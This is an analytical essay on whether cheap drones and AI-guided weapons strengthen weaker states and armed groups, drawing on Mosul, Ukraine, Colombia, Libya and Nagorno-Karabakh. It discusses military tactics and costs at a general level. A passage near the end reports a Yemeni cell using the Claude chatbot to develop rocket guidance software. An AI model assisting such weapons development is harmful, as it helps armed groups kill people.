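# Whether small states and non-state actors gain military power from AI and drones

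## Weaker actors, their drones and what counts as military power

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. For most of their history, armed drones belonged to a small number of states, which flew them from airfields. Since about 2016, many armed groups have fitted explosives to small civilian drones and flown them against regular armies, and some states that never had a working air force have acquired larger models. Some recent drones carry artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that recognises a target in the camera picture and steers towards it. Soldiers and scholars disagree about whether these changes shift military power towards weaker actors, meaning small or poor states and non-state armed groups whose opponents have more money, troops and aircraft.

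The question has no single answer, partly because "weaker actor" can mean a government with a treasury or a band of forty fighters. The answer can also change within months, since an advantage may last only until the opponent adapts. The largest difficulty is that "military power" can mean at least four things. An actor may be able to hurt its opponent by killing soldiers, burning fuel or frightening a town. It may be able to deny an area, which means stopping the opponent from using a road, an airfield or a stretch of sea without controlling the place itself. It may be able to take and hold ground, which requires people who stay there. And it may be able to win its political aim, such as independence, a change of government or the departure of a foreign army. An actor can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a group can hurt an army for years without ever holding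 a town, or lose every town and still outlast an opponent that tires of the war.

### The Islamic State's quadcopters

The Islamic State, a jihadist organisation, captured Mosul in June 2014 and made the city its capital in Iraq. Over the next three years it built up a drone programme that *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) ranks as perhaps the most intensive of any non-state group. The programme relied mainly on commercial quadcopters, the small four-rotor aircraft that hobbyists use for photography.

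In *The Islamic State and Drones*, Rassler (2018) found that the group bought drones and parts through at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers placed some of the orders through front companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing organisation, traced nine drones recovered in Iraq to seven retailers, none of which the brothers had used. One of the nine came from an Indian website in August 2016, was activated in Britain that November and turned up in northern Iraq soon afterwards. A drone strike killed one brother in December 2015 and police arrested several associates within days, but the group evidently had other suppliers, because its bombing campaign peaked more than a year later.

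The adaptation was simple. Technicians attached a plastic tube and a release rod driven by a small electric motor, so the pilot could drop a 40-millimetre grenade over a target. They made the tail fins from plastic, metal or wood, depending on what they had.

The group's paperwork was more unusual. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at the US military academy, examined 21 of its documents from 2015. They included a standard four-page mission report with flight coordinates, equipment checklists and a space to record success or failure. The six mission types that an operator could tick included "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane". The group was therefore planning for armed drones about a year before one of its drones first killed someone, in October 2016. By the spring of 2017, according to Rassler's figures, it was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month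 across Iraq and Syria.

Drones were at least as important for observation as for bombing. *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet* (Chovil, 2018) is an account by a US infantry officer who served alongside the Iraqi forces retaking the city. The defenders blocked streets with cars and rubble to push the Iraqi columns into narrow routes. A drone pilot then watched the column from above, corrected the aim of the mortar teams and guided the driver of a car bomb past the obstacles. The car might travel only four blocks from a garage before it exploded, so the jets overhead seldom had time to react.

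General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, described the best-known episode (Larter 2017). He said about 70 drones flew within 24 hours, up to 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. The troops could respond only with small arms. Thomas placed the day "five or six months" before May 2017, which means late 2016, while Rassler puts it in early 2017. Chovil recalls a similar day with more than 30 drones at the start of the assault on west Mosul, but it is unclear whether he and Thomas mean the same events.

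The drones killed few people directly. Rassler cites military officials who believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people and injured dozens more. The injury count is probably too low, because a surgeon in Mosul spoke of at least ten drone casualties a day in February 2017, a rate that would pass "dozens" within a week. Even so, these are small numbers for a battle in which Iraqi forces may have lost as many as 8,200 dead, according to Spencer and Geroux (2021). The officials counted only casualties from bombs that the drones dropped, which leaves out soldiers killed by suicide car bombs that drones guided. Spencer and Geroux record 482 suicide car bombs in the battle.

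American advisers responded by mounting a jammer, which blocks the radio signals a drone depends on, on an armoured truck behind the leading Iraqi unit. By Chovil's account, this broke the deadlock the next day, because jammed quadcopters often hovered in place and soldiers could shoot them down. Coalition aircraft bombed Islamic State's drone depots, workshops and pilot schools over the summer. DJI, the Chinese manufacturer of the group's favourite model, added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria to its software, and the Pentagon began a $700 million counter-drone programme. By September 2017, observers reported only seven Islamic State drones in a month.

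The Iraqi prime minister declared Mosul liberated on 9 July 2017, after a nine-month battle that his government had expected to last three. Nobody can say how much of the delay the drones caused. Spencer and Geroux also point to the dense old city, heavy rain, exhausted units and an Iraqi decision to stop using tanks. In terms of the four meanings of power, the Islamic State could use drones to hurt its opponents and, for some days, to deny them particular streets, but it could not hold the city and lost the state it had proclaimed.

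The difference between access and integration helps to explain the outcome. Access means being able to buy, build or be given a weapon. Integration means combining the weapon with trained people, supply, intelligence and other forces so that it serves a military aim. In Mosul, access was close to equal by the end because the Iraqis bought commercial quadcopters too. The Islamic State had connected its drones to mortars and car bombs, while the Iraqis connected theirs to the air power of an international coalition. A cheap drone camera was far more dangerous when a jet could strike what it showed.

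The Islamic State, though, had a good deal of integration as well as access, with buyers, workshops, mission reports and drone-guided car bombs. It still lost to an enemy with at least eight times as many fighters. Braun argues in *Miniature Menace* that a group also needs enough strength to absorb the retaliation its drones provoke, and enough standing to survive embarrassing failures. Braun thinks the Islamic State stopped flying because it could no longer bear those consequences, rather than because drones had become hard to get. That is plausible, but the group was losing its factories, pilots and territory in the same months, and the evidence does not separate these causes.

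### Kinds of drone

The quadcopter is the easiest drone to obtain. Chávez and Swed put the price of hobby models at a few hundred dollars and that of larger commercial ones at thousands to tens of thousands. Those flown over Mosul cost about $2,000, according to Thomas. Quadcopters had a range of a few kilometres in 2017, and by 2023 the best consumer models had an advertised range of about 20. They need batteries, a radio link and very little training. Libyan rebels who bought a small Canadian surveillance drone in 2011 learned to use it in barely a day, according to someone connected with its maker.

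An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera, often straight into the target. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of those now used in West Africa at a few hundred dollars. Their range is again a few kilometres, or a few tens of kilometres at most. Each attack destroys the drone, so the user needs a steady supply of drones and explosive charges. Hitting a moving vehicle also takes a practised pilot.

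A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and is destroyed when it strikes. An FPV drone flown into a truck fits that description, but the term usually refers to larger, winged aircraft such as the Iranian Shahed. These can fly hundreds of kilometres or more and, by most public estimates, cost tens of thousands of dollars each. They need no runway and no pilot during the flight, but they do need engines, navigation equipment, a sizeable warhead and the target's coordinates. Armed groups have mostly depended on a state for these. In 2020, Chávez and Swed identified three non-state groups with military-grade drones of any sort (Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis), all sponsored by Iran.

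Large armed drones drop guided weapons and return to base. They cost millions of dollars each and need a runway, a control station, maintenance crews and a long-distance data link. Chávez and Swed considered them out of reach for armed groups and poorer states. That still looks right for groups without state backing, but it looks outdated for states, since Türkiye in particular now sells such aircraft to many governments, including some in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

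### Who steers and who chooses the target

A pilot steers a remotely controlled drone by radio all the way to the target and watches the video it sends back, so jamming either signal can end the attack. Terminal guidance addresses this weakness. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software then steers the drone through the last moments of the attack without a link to the pilot. The link often fails in those moments because the drone is flying low behind buildings or hills, or because the jammer is beside the target. A person has still chosen what to hit, as with a long-range drone that flies to coordinates someone entered before launch.

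An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. For example, a drone might be sent over a stretch of road to strike any tank that its software recognises there. It can be hard for observers to distinguish an autonomous drone from a piloted one. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video from Mali in which a quadcopter "locks on" to a military vehicle and dives, but viewers cannot tell from such footage whether software or a pilot was steering.

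The drones in a swarm exchange information and coordinate, for instance by dividing up targets or closing the gap when one is lost. Swarming is different from autonomy, because a person may still choose the swarm's targets and an autonomous weapon may fly alone. Writers often call any large group of drones a swarm. Chovil calls the 30 drones over the Iraqi troops one of the first tactical swarms, but nothing in his account suggests that they did more than fly at the same time under separate pilots.

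With terminal guidance, a weaker actor has less need for a skilled pilot and an unbroken signal, but it needs suitable processors and software that works on its intended targets. Coordinating a swarm requires more of both processors and software.

### How far drones have spread

In *On the Horizon*, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) argue that developments in the war in Ukraine keep lowering the barriers to using drones in larger numbers, at higher speed and over longer distances. In Nigeria, one barrier seems to have fallen quickly. Braun cited Boko Haram, a jihadist group there, as the example of an organisation that lacked the international contacts to import drones. Islamic State West Africa Province, which split from Boko Haram, has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, according to data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade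 drones for attacks* (2026) describes an armed group in the country that now builds its own drones.

Drone use has also spread worldwide. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that the number of non-state groups carrying out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today* (2025) that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

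The 6 and the 91 are yearly figures, while the 469 is cumulative and includes every group that tried it once and gave up. Reading the three as one series would greatly overstate the speed of the spread.

Drone attacks in Colombia have risen steeply. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) cites ACLED's figures of one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures for the same years differ, at 0, 61 and 333. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) reports that the country's ombudswoman recorded 121 attacks in the first five months of 2026, with 21 people killed and 145 wounded, and that a third of the casualties were civilians. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026) puts the number of attacks at 318 by 1 October and reports that the government had not yet signed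 a contract for the $1.9 billion defence system it had promised.

However, counts of users and attacks do not measure power. A group is counted from its first attempt, even if its bombs fail to explode, like the two that al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali dropped on a rival militia in 2023. A resistance movement made up of many small bands, like Myanmar's, is counted as many users, while a unified one would be counted once. Colombia's figures amount to about one death for every six attacks. They are good evidence that armed groups can hurt soldiers and civilians in more places than before (41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 in 2024), but they do not show whether any group holds more land as a result or is closer to getting what it wants from the state. Vision of Humanity attributes just under 2 per cent of battle deaths worldwide in 2023 to drones, a share that has probably grown since as FPV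 drones have spread.

Some analysts, including Allen (2026) in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, argue that drones favour the weak because easier access has given non-state groups an advantage over governments that once had sole control of the air. Others argue that power goes to whoever can organise, supply and adapt the weapons. They say that strong states and their clients usually have more adoption capacity, which is the money and organisational ability needed to make full use of a new weapon.

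## The argument that cheap drones and AI strengthen weaker actors

Khattak argues in *From Iran To Ukraine* that jets and fleets are no longer the only measure of military superiority, because inexpensive drones now count too. An online forum post, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, makes the stronger claim that drones have let Iran and Ukraine neutralise the conventional forces of great powers. Its evidence includes Russia's loss of a third of its fleet (the figure usually refers to the Black Sea Fleet) to a country without a navy.

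Iran and Ukraine are states with arms industries, so their successes are weak evidence of what insurgents could achieve. For armed groups, the argument depends on whether drones can make up for what they lack, mainly aircraft, money, trained pilots and allies willing to take risks.

### A substitute for an air force

*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) begins with prices. A commercial drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million and a fighter jet tens of millions. A group with $5 million could therefore buy one helicopter or 5,000 drones at $1,000 each. The helicopter would also need a crew, mechanics and a landing site, and the group could lose it quickly.

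Small drones let an actor see targets from the air and strike them. This is a large gain for an actor that had no aircraft before, even though small drones replace only part of an air force, since they cannot move troops or carry heavy bombs. In Sudan's civil war, the army at first had the only aircraft, and Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones have since made its fight with the rebel Rapid Support Forces more even.

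Schwartz and colleagues expect this to make civil wars more likely. People considering a revolt have to judge whether they could survive against a better-armed government, and cheap air power improves their odds. This is plausible, but the article supports it with examples rather than by comparing places where rebels could easily get drones with places where they could not. Governments can also use drones to catch a revolt early. Schwartz and colleagues mention China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and a Congolese drone strike in January 2024 that killed the intelligence chief of the M23 rebels but did not stop the group's rebellion.

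Their argument that drones make civil wars longer is better supported. When both sides watch the ground all day, an attacker can rarely gather troops unseen, and the defender can send many cheap, accurate weapons at anyone who leaves cover. These conditions make it hard for the government to win quickly. They help rebels survive and deny ground to the government, but also make it harder for rebels to capture towns. The effect disappears when one side has few drones or poor air defences, as Armenia did in Nagorno-Karabakh. In Ethiopia the government had the drones, and Schwartz and colleagues think this may have made it less willing to negotiate.

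### Sponsors who risk little

A foreign government that sends drones to a civil war instead of jets risks money and some embarrassment, but it doesn't risk having to explain dead or captured pilots to its public. Schwartz and colleagues consider this political advantage more important than the low price of drones. Iran has armed Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis with drones. In Sudan, they report, the United Arab Emirates supplied the Rapid Support Forces with Chinese drones (the Emirates deny arming them), while Iran and Egypt supplied the army. Because foreign governments can supply drones to both sides, this help does not always favour the weaker one.

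Their most striking example is M23, which captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities of the eastern Congo, in early 2025 with the help of Rwandan drone strikes. They contrast this with the group's failed rebellion of 2012–13, when it had no air support. But M23 also captured Goma in November 2012, without drones, and left under international pressure, which weakens the contrast. The drones probably helped in the later campaign, but United Nations investigators also reported thousands of Rwandan soldiers fighting beside M23, which is far more support than cheap technology alone.

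### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost exchange compares what the attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, the United States has been spending millions of dollars to intercept "five-figure Shaheds" over the Strait of Hormuz. That puts the price of each drone between $10,000 and $100,000. If one interceptor missile costs $1 million (an illustrative figure that is low for the most advanced missiles) and stops one drone, the defender spends 10 to 100 times as much as the attacker.

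A $1 million missile costs 20 times as much as the $50,000 drone it shoots down. At these prices, a hundred drones cost the attacker $5 million, and shooting them down costs the defender $100 million, or $200 million if it fires two missiles at each drone to be safe. The defender may also run out of missiles long before it runs out of money. On this argument, a weaker actor can wear down a much richer opponent even if every drone is shot down.

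The usual reply is that the defender should weigh the price of a missile against the damage the drone would do, not against the price of the drone. If an unopposed drone has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target and a missile has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, firing the missile prevents, on average, 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of the damage that a hit would do. A $1 million missile is therefore worth firing whenever a hit would do more than about $2.2 million in damage. That easily justifies protecting a warship, a fuel depot or a barracks full of soldiers, but not an empty truck.

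The defender's budget matters too. If the attacker has $500 million a year for weapons and the defender has $500 billion, the hundred drones cost the attacker 1 per cent of its budget, while the hundred missiles cost the defender 0.02 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the defender's advantage, because the defender has other commitments and cannot spend its whole budget on one enemy.

Cheaper defences lower the ratio. Suppose the defender needs three small interceptor drones, at $5,000 each, to stop one $50,000 attack drone. It then spends $15,000 per attacker, and the ratio falls from 20 to 0.3. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) also lists machine guns and lasers among the defences with a low cost per shot. Most cheap defences have a short range, though, so a defender with hundreds of sites needs a great many of them. The cost exchange favours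 the attacker most when the defender has only missiles designed to shoot down aircraft, so I think the attacker's advantage is real but quite possibly temporary.

### Software in place of the pilot and the radio link

The form of AI that matters most for small drones now is terminal guidance, in which software takes over from the pilot for the last moments of an attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, makes a terminal guidance module for FPV drones called the TFL-1.

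The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that such guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones. The finding is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have an incentive to report a high hit rate.

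Software that improves a drone's hit rate even modestly could pay for itself. In a hypothetical case, a $500 drone that hits one time in five costs $2,500 per hit. Software that adds $100 to the price and doubles the hit rate would cut that to $1,500. The group also needs fewer practised pilots, who may take longer to replace than drones.

Some drones already go beyond this. The Hornet, which Ukraine flies against Russian supply convoys, can recognise and select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to the pilot, according to an analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. In that mode it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the article calls it only partly AI-guided. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an earlier stage, in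 which people still decided whether to attack.

Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Hezbollah has used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video without a radio signal. Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) reports that these drones are cheap, hard to detect and immune to jamming, and that Israel was rushing to counter them. The cable doesn't help an unskilled pilot, but a group that can get enough of it has less reason to use AI.

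### Home-made autonomy

For *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), Paul Scharre looked into how hard it would be for a private person to build an autonomous weapon. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. He watched a drone find a crashed helicopter by itself, using a free image-recognition program that a researcher had downloaded and retrained to recognise helicopters. Scharre, who had taken one programming course in college, then went online and quickly found free software that could recognise people.

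Scharre also visited a robotics class at a selective high school in Virginia. The teacher told him that a project that had once taken students two years now took nine weeks, because they could build on better free software and components. He concluded that individuals as well as states already had access to the technology for lethal autonomous weapons. In a talk about the book, he added that the aircraft itself was simple enough for school students to build, and that the power of such systems lay in their autonomy.

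This is good evidence that the parts and the knowledge are easy to find. It is weaker evidence that an amateur could make a working weapon, since nobody in the chapter made one, and the book's next chapter gives a reason for doubt. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the twelve engagements involving the highly automated Patriot air-defence system were friendly fire. Scharre attributes this partly to poor testing and training, and partly to unexpected conditions. An armed group with no test range would probably do worse than the US Army, although a group that does not care whom it kills could tolerate more mistakes.

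Kreps (2021) explains in *Democratizing Harm* why governments would struggle to keep this technology to themselves. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money, scarce materials and specialised scientists, and the few states that have them work hard to stop others from getting them. Much AI software, by contrast, is free to copy, and companies and universities develop it mainly for civilian purposes. A ban would be hard to enforce and would bind the governments that signed it, not the groups that worry them. Kreps prefers narrower measures, such as software limits on where a commercial drone can fly.

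The comparison with nuclear weapons is convincing about how easily groups can get AI, but it is less helpful for judging how much power they gain from it. One nuclear bomb would transform the position of whoever held it, while a copied image-recognition program is only as useful as the drones, explosives and people a group has to use with it.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In the film, terrorists get hold of tiny autonomous drones that find their targets by facial recognition, and use them to carry out massacres. In an interview that Kallenborn quotes, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the film, argued that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want."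 A thousand autonomous drones might require only a few people, rather than the thousand needed to fire as many rifles.

Scharre replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017) that the film was "very much science fiction". He objected to four of its assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction
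- no effective defence against them exists
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks

He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, trap and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. But he conceded that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common.

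Russell and several colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his reply, excerpted in CNAS (2018) and in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react, which he saw as a matter of politics and sociology as much as engineering. He predicted that non-state groups would launch more drone attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and would eventually use drones that coordinated with one another. He still thought these attacks were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction.

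The evidence since then mostly favours Scharre on the scale of non-state attacks. Drone attacks in Colombia, for example, have killed people, but far fewer than the attacks in the film. The growth of mass production supports Russell's side. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine went from seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to more than 500 making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Ukraine builds these for the battlefield, and most still have pilots, but it is now plausible that a government could make small armed drones by the million. It is harder to predict how many will leak to other users, and how many of those will have good autonomous software. Chicken wire also seems unlikely to protect people in an open street.

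### Many drones or a swarm

Kallenborn's 2020 study falls between the two positions. He argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms would count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill large numbers of people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He thinks they would be very effective against crowds and infantry but poor at deterring an enemy state, because so many defences exist. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, but admits that nobody knew how well many of them worked.

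Kallenborn also separates true swarms, in which the drones coordinate among themselves, from "drones en masse", which people coordinate directly or program in advance. A group can fairly easily buy commercial drones and launch them together, but building a true swarm is a serious technical problem, and he expected it to be especially hard for non-state actors. He found free software for controlling many drones at once, but no commercial software for a true swarm. A true swarm also has an added weakness, because a defender can attack the communication between the drones.

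In 2020 Kallenborn knew of no true swarm that had been used in combat. But *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ukraine's army now uses small groups of drones that decide among themselves which will attack first and when. The software, from the American start-up Swarmer, at least partly solves the coordination problem, but Swarmer works with a state's army.

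Sustained attacks also require an industry. According to the Australian centre's figures, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. A group that smuggles in a few dozen at a time might stockpile enough for one large attack, but it could not repeat it every night.

Kallenborn returned to the subject in *From Autonomy to Swarms* (HSToday, 2025), written with John Sullivan, a retired police officer. The article opens with Ukraine's strike of June 2025, in which 117 small quadcopters hidden in trucks attacked five Russian airbases. The United States estimated that the drones hit 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 of them. Kallenborn and Sullivan present the strike as a grim sign of what the American homeland could face, and argue that criminals and terrorists are also moving toward more drones, more autonomy and perhaps swarms.

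The strike is strong evidence that cheap drones can destroy very expensive aircraft deep inside a great power's territory. Because Ukraine is weaker than Russia, the strike supports the argument for states, but it is poor evidence that the argument holds for armed groups. Ukraine's security service, which planned the operation, had to choose the targets, get the drones into Russia undetected and coordinate the launches at bases thousands of kilometres apart. Few armed groups have an organisation that could do this. Kallenborn and Sullivan say that a non-state actor would find such an attack "quite difficult", and they remind officials that a novel weapon is not necessarily a better one. They expect ordinary bollards, for instance, to work as well against a self-driving car full of explosives as against any other car bomb.

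### Who has used AI guidance

The clearest reports of autonomous attacks involve states. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten fully autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test about two years earlier. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target, a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in July 2026.

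There is much less evidence for non-state groups. Kreps discusses a United Nations report on Libya, where forces of the UN-backed government used a Turkish quadcopter with an autonomous mode in March 2020. The report leaves it unclear whether the drone attacked anyone in that mode, and Kreps acknowledges that these forces were not strictly a non-state actor.

Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reports that a cell in northern Yemen used the chatbot Claude to develop guidance and control software for rockets and missiles, work that would otherwise have needed a team of engineers. The cell test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. For groups with many fighters but few programmers, this kind of help with design may prove more useful than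 software that picks out a target in flight.

Neither case shows a non-state group hitting a target with an AI-guided drone. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, since footage of an attack seldom shows whether AI guided the drone. Still, specialists mostly write about these groups' use of AI as a future development. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage argue that terrorist drone use advances in bursts, and that by early 2025 it had changed little since the Islamic State's innovations of 2015–17, apart from the Houthis' long-range drones. They expect AI and autonomy to start the next burst. In ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), Rassler describes the drone skills of African extremist groups as "mostly homegrown" and says that the groups can learn what they need about the war in Ukraine from YouTube and Instagram.

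## The argument that organisation and support matter more than access

A person can learn from a video how to arm a drone, but a force that flies drones every day needs more. Sandor Fabian, a former Hungarian special forces officer, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that it needs, among other things, trained operators, mechanics, batteries, spare parts, secure communications, intelligence about targets and protection against jamming. The public seldom sees these needs, he argues, because soldiers post videos of successful strikes and not of drones that crashed or lost their signal. If he is right, cheap drones make access to the weapon more equal but not the ability to integrate it into a force, because a richer opponent already has most of what Fabian lists or can get it from an ally.

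### Money and the ability to reorganise

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, makes a general version of this argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, an actor needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Together these make up its adoption capacity. Rich actors therefore have an advantage when an innovation is expensive, as do flexible organisations when it requires them to reorganise.

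According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, aircraft carriers demand a lot of money and reorganisation, so most countries chose to threaten other navies' carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build their own. Nuclear weapons, another of the book's cases, cost an enormous amount but require little reorganisation.

Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group must change a great deal to adopt it. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), explains that armed groups had traditionally trained their members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, skills a suicide bomber does not need. Older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it. Al-Qaeda, which had no such habits, sent commanders to learn from the far more experienced Hezbollah before its 1998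 attacks on two American embassies in East Africa. Among religiously motivated groups, Horowitz found that very new ones were likely to adopt suicide bombing and that the likelihood fell sharply as groups aged.

Under this theory, stronger militaries therefore do not always have the advantage. A new armed group may adopt a cheap weapon faster than an army with slow purchasing rules and generals who spent their careers in tank units.

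In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide-bombing case and found that it did not support the theory once they had corrected what they saw as problems in the original design. In their results, groups that fought very powerful states were more likely to use suicide attacks. They also argued, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. The dispute matters for drones because, if need drives adoption more than flexibility does, the weakest actors should be the most eager to use them.

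Horowitz's later work gives more weight to access. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) write in *Stealth and Scale* that weak powers can now get precise weapons far more easily than in the past, and cheaply enough to use them in large numbers. Horowitz calls this "precise mass". In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, he says that almost any country, and some sophisticated militant groups, can now carry out some kind of precision strike. But he adds that the militaries that win in such periods tend to be both wealthy and good at reorganising. Prussia, for example, did not invent the railway, the rifle or the telegraph, but it used them better than France did in 1870.

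### Hiding and finding

The two Gillis also helped develop the best-known theory of why drones have not overturned the balance between strong and weak. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders.

Aircraft and air defences have each tried to find the other while staying hidden since the 1960s, when radars and guided missiles became so good that an aircraft they could detect was in serious danger. An aircraft stands out against an empty sky, cannot take cover and can survive very little damage, so it must avoid detection unless someone first blinds or destroys the defences. A radar also risks being found, because it searches the sky by sending out signals that give away its position. Its crew must use it sparingly, move often and learn to tell real aircraft from decoys.

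Doing this well requires much more than aircraft. The attacker needs reconnaissance to locate the radars, decoys to get their crews to switch them on, jammers to disrupt them, and missiles that home in on radar signals. The defender needs radars and missiles for both high and low altitudes, a network that connects them, and crews who can pack up and move quickly.

Large drones must survive the same competition. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), Calcara and colleagues write that Russian early-warning radars can detect a large drone from up to about 200 kilometres away. They therefore expect drones to get through only when the attacker is better overall at this competition than the defender. They also expect the stronger side to use drones more, since it can afford the supporting equipment. If drones helped the weaker side, that side should rely on them most, especially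 when close to defeat.

### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara and colleagues tested these expectations on three wars that others had presented as proof of a drone revolution. In western Libya, General Khalifa Haftar tried to capture Tripoli from the UN-recognised government. The two sides carried out more than 1,040 recorded drone strikes between April and November 2019. Haftar was stronger at first. Emirati pilots flew Chinese drones for him, and the Emirates had supplied Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems. Turkey gave Tripoli twelve of its TB2 drones that summer, but Haftar's forces eliminated nearly all of them within a few months.

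Turkey then sent Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, a jamming system called Koral and people who knew how to use them. (Calcara and colleagues date this to November 2019 in one article and January 2020 in the other.) The missiles shot down Haftar's drones, while the jamming blinded his air defences and let Tripoli's drones fly again. Turkey had also brought in about 15,000 Syrian mercenaries by the summer of 2020. Tripoli broke the siege even though it lost 22 of its 24 drones during the war.

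Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones did not strengthen the weaker side, but that depends on when one judges which side was weaker. Tripoli was weaker in mid-2019, and a year later it had won, partly with drones. The case is strong evidence that a sponsor's support matters, but weaker evidence that drones favour the side that was stronger at the start.

In January 2018, rebels in Syria attacked two Russian bases with small drones. Russian air defences shot down seven, and by Russia's account its electronic warfare specialists took control of the rest. Turkey did much better against the Syrian army in Idlib province in early 2020. It located soldiers through their phones, jammed the army's Russian-made air defences, and used drones to strike targets and direct artillery. Syria shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days, and Turkey lost much of its advantage once Syrian troops stopped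 using mobile phones and sent messages on paper.

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 is the most famous of the three cases. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 propeller planes to fly by remote control and sent them over the front as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the planes, and Azerbaijan struck them with one-way attack drones and missiles that follow radar signals. Turkish jamming blinded many of the remaining radars. Azerbaijan destroyed around 60 air-defence systems early in the war, most of them Soviet designs that could not detect small drones or could not reach them. Its larger drones could then attack tanks and trucks almost freely, and Armenia shot down only two TB2s. Newer Russian equipment worked better against the drones, but it arrived late and in small numbers.

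Even in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, infantry fought the decisive battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to the hilltop city of Shusha and fought its defenders in the streets, while fog kept the drones away. Armenia accepted defeat after the city fell. Azerbaijan is a small state, but it was not the weaker side. It had gas revenue and spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020, and Turkish officers helped run its campaign.

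### Does the theory cover small drones?

These findings concern drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, and the fighting took place before armies used FPV drones in huge numbers. A radar that can detect a TB2 at 200 kilometres is of little use against a quadcopter flying between trees. Calcara and colleagues knew that armed groups in Syria had small drones, but thought these were useful only for ambushes and terror-like attacks.

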